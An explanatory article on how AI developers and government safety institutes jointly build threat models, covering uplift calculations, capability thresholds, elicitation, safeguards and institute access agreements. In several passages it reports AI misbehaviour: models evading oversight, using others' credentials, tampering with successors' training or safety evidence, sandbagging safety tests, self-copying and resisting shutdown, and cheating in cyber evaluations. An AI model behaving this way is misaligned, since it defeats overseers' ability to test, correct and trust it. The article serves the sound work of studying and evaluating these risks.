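# How AI developers and government AI safety institutes work together on threat models

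## What is a threat model, and why build one with a government?

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what an AI system adds at each step. Computer security engineers have long used threat models to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now write them for weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms. They use them to decide what to test before releasing a model and how heavily to protect it afterwards.

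Since 2023, AI developers have done part of their threat modeling with government institutes that study and test advanced AI. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its American counterpart, CAISI, which has had three names in three years. University researchers work with both the developers and the institutes.

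### The parts of a threat model

For example, a small criminal gang might want to extort money from a hospital. The gang is the actor and a ransom is its aim. Its route is to log in with a stolen password, cross the hospital's network to the patient records, and scramble them so that nobody can read them until the hospital pays. The gang can buy a stolen password cheaply. The obstacle is crossing the network, because the hospital has fixed the well-known flaws. Getting across would take a skilled intruder days or weeks, and the gang doesn't have one. An AI model that can do the intruder's work would remove the obstacle. The harm is cancelled operations, diverted ambulances and perhaps deaths.

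Changing one part of a threat model can change its conclusion. A state hacking unit already employs skilled intruders, so the same AI model would mostly help it work faster. If the gang's main difficulty is turning the ransom into spendable cash without getting caught, even a model that is very good at intrusion makes little difference. Knowing that a model "can hack" is therefore of little use without knowing who would use it and which obstacle it would help them overcome.

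What the model adds goes by the name of uplift: how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools available. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that gangs make 200 attempts on hospitals a year, and that without the model one attempt in a hundred succeeds. That is two successful attacks. If the model raises the success rate to three in a hundred, there are six, and the model accounts for four of them. In general:

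extra harm per year = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

The subtraction is easy to misread because "the other tools available" include rival AI models, which also improve. Suppose the gangs could already download a free model that takes them to 2.5 in a hundred. The new model's uplift is then only half a percentage point, or one extra attack a year, but hospitals still suffer six attacks, so a developer could truthfully report low uplift in a year when the danger had tripled.

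The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### When the model is the actor

The hospital case is an example of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. A model can also cause harm by acting on its own. British officials call this loss of control, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as the case "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

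Here the AI model is itself the actor. It may pursue an aim that nobody gave it, or carry out an ordinary instruction by forbidden means, such as using someone else's credentials to finish a programming job. The obstacles are the limits set by its developer or user, such as restricted permissions and human review of its actions. Uplift doesn't apply, since there is no human attacker to compare with and without the model. Testers instead ask whether the model could get around those limits and how readily it tries. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests does not address this kind of threat.

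The two can occur together. A hacker might give a target to an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and the agent might then break into systems the hacker never named. The Cabinet Office warned in the same announcement that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments have prepared for.

### How testers use one

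Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its release. For the hospital case, testers might build a mock network and see how far into it the model gets. Developers tie results like these to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said a model needs stronger protections. One threshold might be the ability to cross a defended network without expert help. Many of the protections are safeguards, measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. If the gangs had no free rival to turn to, safeguards that denied them help in three out of four attempts would cut the extra attacks from four to one. When the developer releases the model, it reports its tests in a document called a system card.

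Failure in a test is harder to interpret than success. A model that breaks into the mock network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may only have had poor instructions, and a determined criminal might write better ones. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training, and a reassuring result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

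Refusals cause a similar problem, because when a model declines a task, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded. They therefore want a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Developers "frequently" supply CAISI with such copies, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US measurement agency that houses CAISI.

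The United States has no settled official method even for measuring uplift. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring it.

### Who knows what

The developer can fill in only some of the numbers in the earlier arithmetic. It has the model, so it can measure how far the model gets with its safeguards on and off, and it can search its usage records for people who are already asking for this sort of help. It has little idea how many gangs there are, how skilled they are or which step is holding them up. Police and intelligence agencies know some of this. For a hostile state's weapons programme, they may be the only people outside that state who do.

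Developers also have difficulty judging a model's answers about weapons. If a model answers a question about how to design a nuclear device, most company staff cannot tell whether the answer is right, and the law may forbid the people who can tell from explaining why. Someone with a security clearance therefore has to evaluate the answer.

Both institutes can call on such people. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that UK AISI's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which works with the institute on scientific abilities that have both peaceful and military uses. CAISI convenes a taskforce of national security specialists from across the US government. CAISI's formal brief of June 2025 was to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements NIST announced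 in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Governments don't have the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand one over and depends on goodwill. Access comes through voluntary agreements. Governments are also short of people who understand the technology from the inside, though UK AISI has partly fixed this. It pays less than the private sector but has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

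Academics seldom have access to secret information or unreleased models, but they know their subjects. A working virologist, for example, can say which laboratory steps beginners tend to fail, regardless of what the textbook suggests. Academics also have methods for measuring uplift, such as trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. The British government sought this expertise early. Its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI in November 2023, recruited professors from Cambridge and Oxford in its first eleven weeks, according to a September 2023 progress report on the AI Security Institute's website. In October 2024 the institute offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000.

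Outsiders cannot check a threat model that combines classified intelligence with a company's private records, so they must take much of it on trust.

### From Bletchley to a network of institutes

UK AISI began with a warning from the companies that it now assesses. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with profound implications for national security, among other things. That November he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own at the same time.

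The AI Security Institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and in April the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. Other governments set up their own bodies. Of those below, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate, under the EU's AI Act.

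| Country | Founded | Parent or host body | Present name | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Cabinet Office | AI Security Institute | No |
| United States | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | No |
| European Union | 2024 | European Commission | European AI Office | Yes |
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | AI Safety Institute | No |
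| Singapore | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Singapore AI Safety Institute | No |
| South Korea | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Safety Institute | No |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | No |
| France | 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | No |
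| Australia | 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Australian AI Safety Institute | No |

Two of these entries are recent. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister divided up that department's functions and moved the institute to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out these changes. The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. Its present name comes from President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). Congress allocates the American body $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center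 for AI safety* (2026).

### The renamings of 2025

The name changes of 2025 had more to do with threats. In 2023 Sunak had promised that the British institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled. In February 2025 Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the institute's name. The threats he named in his letter were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a lead in testing models from any country, open or closed.

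Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). The institute's testing record mostly supports him. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities, along with the strength of safeguards. But the institute's remit had been wider than its tests, and the renaming did narrow that remit.

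Britain kept loss of control on its list of risks. Kyle ended his letter by raising the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves". Within a month, the institute had published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It mentions covert and malicious behaviour only in adversaries' AI systems, where the worry is a hidden backdoor. It does not address the risk of an American model escaping its own developer's control. Lutnick also gave CAISI the diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a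 turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The list of duties supports this reading, although the two institutes had already been studying the misuse threats at its core.

The institutes' shared forum also changed its name. Ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were Kenya and the nine listed in the table, including Australia, which did not yet have an institute. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

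The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the network's first guide to good practice, which is about how to define what a test is for, make results comparable and improve elicitation. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about weapons, cyber datasets and ways round safeguards. A working threat model needs those details, so a ten-member network is a better place to agree on testing methods than to build threat models.

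Pairs of governments can share more. Under a memorandum that Britain and Australia signed on 25 May 2026, their institutes will share research findings and information on what the most advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks. Staff may also move between the institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* does not list access to the models among the terms. The British and American institutes had agreed to share such access two years earlier.

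## How is a joint threat model built, step by step?

Developers and governments start with a harm and work towards a test that could show whether a model makes that harm more likely. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers most of the steps in between. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, wrote this voluntary guide (AI 800-1) and released a second draft for comment in January 2025. Developers describe their own threat models in safety frameworks, which list each company's capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one.

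For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests that the developer assess its model's abilities. Government agencies can supply ready-made "threat profiles", NIST's term for threat models of misuse, but the developer still makes most of the decisions.

### Choose the harm

A model that can answer almost any question could contribute to almost any harm, so a developer needs a rule for leaving things out. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet five conditions before the company tracks it closely:

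- There is a plausible path from the AI's abilities to the harm.
- Tests can measure those abilities.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

The gang's attack on a hospital does not meet the severity condition. OpenAI would count such attacks only if AI let gangs multiply them across a whole economy.

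The other two companies choose differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built on four threat models, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on four areas of risk. The table shows where each company has set a threshold.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes |
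| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |
| Models that act against human control | Yes | Under study | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At this step, a developer can mistakenly leave out a harm because it is hard to measure. OpenAI studies some risks that it does not track, including a model that deliberately does badly in safety tests and one that copies itself and resists shutdown. These risks may be no less dangerous than the ones it tracks.

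Governments can give feedback at this stage, but they don't approve the threat models. OpenAI takes feedback "where appropriate" from the US government, academics and industry bodies, and then a group of its own leaders approves the threat models. Officials have a larger role in nuclear risk, where OpenAI would consult them on strengthening safeguards because much of the relevant information is classified.

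### Describe the actors

NIST separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory, a single scientist with a doctorate or similar experience, and a person or small group with bad intentions and little expertise. NIST suggests rating each actor on scientific experience, available time, access to materials and skill with AI models, including the ability to get round safeguards or steal a model.

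A gang and a state may need separate threat models even for the same ability, such as finding security flaws automatically.

The developers specify in their thresholds which actors they are concerned about. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons covers help to "novices", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic considers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it considers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and it says it focuses on teams that real attackers could realistically assemble. An intelligence agency is better placed than a company to judge whether such teams exist.

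Choosing the wrong actor can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer is worried about a lone scientist but recruits first-year students for its trial because they are easier to find. The students may fail at the lab work with or without the model, and the developer would conclude that the model doesn't help. The scientist, who is skilled at lab work but lacks one piece of specialist knowledge, might gain a great deal from it. NIST acknowledges that testers may be unable to reproduce a real attacker's resources, and that imitating an attacker faithfully could be dangerous or unethical.

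### Break the route into stages and find the obstacle

The hospital gang has to complete five stages. Here they are, each with an invented chance of success if the gang has completed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Buy a working password | 90% |
| Log in unnoticed | 90% |
| Cross the network to the patient records | 5% |
| Scramble the records | 90% |
| Collect the ransom | 55% |

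The chance of completing the whole route is the product of the five:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

If a model made the password stage certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 2.2%. If it instead raised the chance of crossing the network from 5% to 7.5%, the total would rise to 3%. The same amount of help raises the total far more at the hardest stage than elsewhere, which is why threat modelers spend so much effort finding that stage. If the model made the crossing certain, the total would jump to about 40%, and collecting the ransom would become the hardest stage.

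Intruders can retry a failed stage or find a way around it, so simply multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage may understate their overall chances. It also leaves out routes the modelers never thought of.

Investigators of past attacks, laboratory scientists and intelligence analysts can help to find the obstacle. NIST recommends drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and academic researchers have methods for turning expert opinion into estimates. Developers also consult each other. OpenAI, for example, works with rival companies on cyber threat models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* quotes the company as saying that threat modeling identifies "where critical bottlenecks exist for different threat actors".

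NIST cautions that harm often requires physical infrastructure and a means of distribution as well as knowledge, and that existing controls on dangerous materials may matter much more than anything a model can do. Developers tend to look for obstacles their product can remove, so they may focus too much on attackers' lack of knowledge, which a language model can supply.

### Ask what the model adds there

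Uplift is measured by comparing the model with a baseline, and published methods use different baselines. NIST would use the tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from reporting low uplift merely because rival models have improved too. But it exaggerates the benefit of withholding a model, since attackers in 2026 would still have newer tools than those of 2021. A developer that wants to know how dangerous the world has become needs the fixed baseline. One that is deciding whether to release a particular model also needs a baseline that includes current tools.

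Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it decides whether to release its own. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. Every developer can make this argument about the others, and Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of it. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the total risk is small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report.

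When the model itself is the actor, the modelers look instead at what it can access and whether it could hide its actions. Anthropic's threat model concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. The company thinks these conditions are most likely to occur in the near term inside a major AI company, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

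### Set a capability threshold

Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from threat models. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm through one of those paths.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical level. A model may keep improving between full assessments, and the alert should go off before the model can reach the critical level unexamined.

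Many thresholds are worded loosely enough that the developer has room to decide whether a model has met them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons requires the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results put a model over either threshold, and a developer under commercial pressure could keep concluding that its models fell short.

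Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. One version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. According to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. The two differ because doubling researchers' useful hours does not necessarily double progress. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities.

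The current policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so "double the rate of progress" means roughly an 81-fold increase in one year. This is much easier to check, although somebody still has to decide whether AI caused the acceleration.

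OpenAI has a comparably precise threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Nobody can confirm that a model has met this threshold until the acceleration has already gone on for months. OpenAI therefore gives an alternative threshold that might be met sooner, an AI agent better than human research scientists, but that is harder to define.

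Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This resembles a safety case, which UK AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. The institute has published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and an example safety case that relies on safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind uses a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical levels.

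In the hospital gang example, the claim that the model cannot do the job would rest on several smaller claims: the gang can't succeed without crossing a network, the test network is no harder to cross than a real one, and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. If any of these is false, the argument fails. An outside expert can challenge each claim separately, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a verdict that the model is "below the threshold".

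But the developer still judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on a risk report. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, praised the company's new thresholds but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The other two developers' frameworks also rely on internal judgment in this way.

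### Design a test for it

The most informative test would be a real attack, which is usually out of the question. NIST lists several substitutes:

| Substitute | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | An expert in biological security plays an attacker and grades the model's replies |
| Computer environment | The model tries to break into a remote server |
| Uplift study | Novices work on a task with the model's help |
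| Safe stand-in | The model helps someone make a harmless agent with properties similar to a weapon's |
| Single stage | Novices use the model for one especially difficult laboratory step |

NIST recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. This works only if the first test is easier than the real task, because a model that fails an easier version will probably fail the real one, while failing a harder version proves very little. A model that fails at one necessary stage is also unlikely to complete the whole task, but success at one stage doesn't show that it can manage the others.

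Suppose the developer's model scores 95% on a multiple-choice exam about network security, well above most professionals. The exam is easy to run and gives a clear score, but it doesn't test the obstacle an attacker faces in crossing a hospital's network, which is making dozens of decisions in a row while recovering from errors and avoiding alarms. The equivalent mistake in biology is to test textbook knowledge when most people fail at the lab work. NIST notes that tests that are easy to run can raise concerns that more realistic ones do not confirm.

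Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. In 2026 UK AISI showed that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A well-funded attacker can pay for more computing power than these limits allow, and NIST advises testers to account for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's when they interpret a result.

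Google DeepMind expects that outsiders will work harder than its own testers to draw out most of a model's dangerous abilities, but it doubts that anyone will try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. To judge whether a model has reached the AI research threshold, it may therefore use records of its own progress as well as formal tests.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who looks only at the final score may credit a model with an intrusion that relied on a shortcut unavailable in a real network.

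Safeguards need a separate test, in which a "red team" acts as the attacker and tries to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. NIST suggests comparing the team's skill, time and money with those of the actor in the threat model, and making the team's task easier if the team has less than the actor would. The developer provides the model, and institutes and outside specialists can provide realistic tasks and expert graders.

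### Put numbers on it

A fuller version of the earlier formula gives the total expected harm, instead of only the part that a model adds:

expected yearly harm = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

In an example with invented numbers, 200 extortion gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs its victims $1 million.

200 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $40 million

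An AI model then lets each gang make 15 attempts, and 3% succeed.

200 × 15 × 0.03 × $1 million = $90 million

The model has added $50 million a year in harm. If it had raised only the success rate, the total would have been $60 million instead of $90 million. Testers who measure only success per attempt would therefore miss $30 million of the harm, because the model also makes attempts quicker and cheaper.

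Suppose safeguards keep 60% of the gangs from getting the model's help. Those 120 gangs carry on as before and cause $24 million of damage. The other 80 get help and cause $36 million. The total is $60 million, so the safeguards prevent $30 million of harm. This assumes that the 120 gangs don't turn to another AI model.

No single party can fill in the whole formula:

| Number | Who could supply it | Why it might be wrong |
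|---|---|---|
| Groups | Police and intelligence agencies | Some groups go undetected, and AI may attract new ones |
| Attempts per group | Police for past years, developers' usage records for the effect of AI | Developers cannot see what groups do with rival models |
| Chance of success without AI | Victims and investigators | Victims conceal attacks, and nobody notices many failures |
| Chance of success with AI | Developers, institutes and academics, through tests | Test conditions differ from real ones |
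| Damage per success | Victims and insurers | A few huge losses can distort the average |
| Share of groups denied help | Developers and red teams | Attackers find new ways round safeguards |

The least certain number in this example is the chance of success with AI. Before release, nobody has seen criminals use the model, so the estimate has to come from a test. If the mock network had no security staff watching it, the true rate might be 2.2% instead of 3%. Without safeguards, the total would then be $66 million, and the model would add $26 million instead of $50 million, so an error of 0.8 percentage points would have nearly doubled the estimate of the model's effect.

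A bigger trial would not easily fix this. Even a thousand attempts could not reliably distinguish a 3% success rate from a 2.2% rate. The two rates would produce about 30 and 22 successes, and either count commonly varies by about five by chance. A bigger trial would also not address the missing security staff.

The figure for safeguards can be badly wrong too. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its filters for eleven months, according to a security blogger's reading of its latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". In the invented example, if the safeguards failed completely and nobody noticed, the total would return to $90 million while the developer kept reporting $60 million.

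The formula is much less useful for catastrophes. Police can count extortion attempts, but a pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help has no past frequency to measure. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. An average also hides the difference between forty attacks a year that cost $1 million each and a 4% annual chance of one that costs $1 billion. Both come to $40 million a year, but a government would prepare for them very differently. NIST accepts verbal ratings as well as numerical ones, and Anthropic uses ratings such as "low" and "very low". Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but outsiders can't easily tell when one is wrong.

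### Revise after results

NIST recommends comparing earlier predictions with what happened after similar models were released. Governments could contribute a good deal to this comparison, since police and intelligence agencies learn about attacks that developers never see.

Test results can also force a change. By August 2026, models scored so highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction. Earlier that year, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its old threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May it also rewrote the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

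OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold for the first time in August 2026. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had. OpenAI based its initial judgment on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and said it would work with government agencies on testing.

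In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set no standard for safeguards at this level and committed only to halting further development until it had one. In August the company introduced stricter security and paused the Astra work that did not yet comply, while some training continued. Whether this was the promised halt depends on whether the new controls counted as the missing standard, and OpenAI did not say that they did in either of its August announcements. The second announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", because capable models had become risky to train and test as well as to release.

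Developers can also revise a threshold to avoid its consequences. If a model sets off one of Google DeepMind's alerts but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it would also be an easy way to get a model released. An outsider who sees only the new threshold cannot tell why the company changed it.

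## What access do the institutes get?

UK AISI and CAISI have more access than most outsiders because the leading developers have agreed to let them test models before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can withhold a particular model.

### The agreements

The American body, CAISI, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its earlier name. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson describes the two partnerships as "ongoing" and governed by "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, sets out what two parties intend to do but usually creates no legal duty to do it.

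In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, this gave it early access to models from all five major American developers, a count that leaves out Meta and Amazon. The agreements cover tests before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST also expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements", meaning CAISI can point out a weakness but the developer decides whether to fix it.

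Britain began testing Google DeepMind's models much earlier. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) said that UK AISI had tested the company's most capable models since the institute opened in November 2023. In December 2025 the company and the institute added a research agreement on monitoring how models reason, on AI's economic effects and on whether models can harm people's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. According to Fortune (2025), Isaac said that neither side pays the other and that the research agreement is separate from the company's other dealings with the institute.

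UK AISI's agreement with Microsoft followed in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for testing high-risk abilities and safeguards, along with research on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations.

In both cases the company described more access than the institute did. Google DeepMind promised to share "proprietary models, data and ideas", while AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only data and ideas. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", whereas the institute wrote about developing methods. The differences may be accidents of drafting, but outsiders can't tell from the announcements.

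UK AISI also has what it calls "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) says both companies gave the institute tools and safeguard details that are not public.

The institutes have explained the purpose of these agreements but disclosed very little about their terms. In their announcements, neither institute says how long before release a developer must hand over a model, how many tests the institute may run, or whether the developer can delay or edit a report. "Pre-deployment evaluation" could mean six weeks with the finished model or two days with an early version. NIST said only that the American agreements have the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". In December 2025, the British government published DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding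 between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), but this is a broader statement of "shared intent" about AI in science and security, separate from the institute's research agreement.

Developers are free to refuse access, and have done so. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had withdrawn the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).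 The system card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, has a section on UK AISI's tests, according to a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Forty evaluations, some of them secret

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if they were spread evenly over the 21 months since its first agreements. The total is hard to interpret because NIST appears to have counted tests of released models as well as unreleased ones, and it gave no breakdown by developer or subject. An evaluation could also be anything from an afternoon of automated questions to a month's work by a team of biologists.

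Outsiders have had even less information since the summer. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports. The public therefore can't tell from the number of tests how much CAISI has learned.

Some of this work would be secret in any case. CAISI's taskforce of specialists from other agencies is called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Staff from across government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

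The agreements provide for classified testing because a test question may itself be secret. For example, if a weapons laboratory tested whether a model could solve a particular design problem, its question would reveal which problem matters. If the tester typed it into the developer's ordinary service, the question would pass through the company's computers and might remain in its records. The tester therefore needs either a copy of the model on a government network or access to a part of the company's system that only people with security clearances can enter. NIST did not say which of these the developers provide.

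Classified testing lets a government learn things it could not safely learn otherwise, but the developer may not get to see the questions, even if it learns that its model did worryingly well on them. Its engineers would then know they had a problem but have little idea what to fix.

### What each kind of access allows

Testers who can use only the public product learn what the public can get from it. To draw other conclusions, they need other kinds of access. The last column of the table shows which kinds the institutes are known to have had.

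| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains uncertain | Known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What ordinary users can get from the model | What it could do if it didn't refuse | Both institutes |
| Reduced-safeguard version | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How hard an attacker would find it to get the same help | CAISI, frequently |
| Reasoning traces | How the model reached its answer, and whether it cheated | Whether the written reasoning is complete | A subject of UK AISI's research with Google DeepMind |
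| Safeguard documentation and filter scores | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and how narrowly | How soon attackers without this information would succeed | UK AISI has had safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Further training | What a thief or determined user could turn the model into | Whether someone with more data or money could go further | UK AISI, on models that anyone can download |
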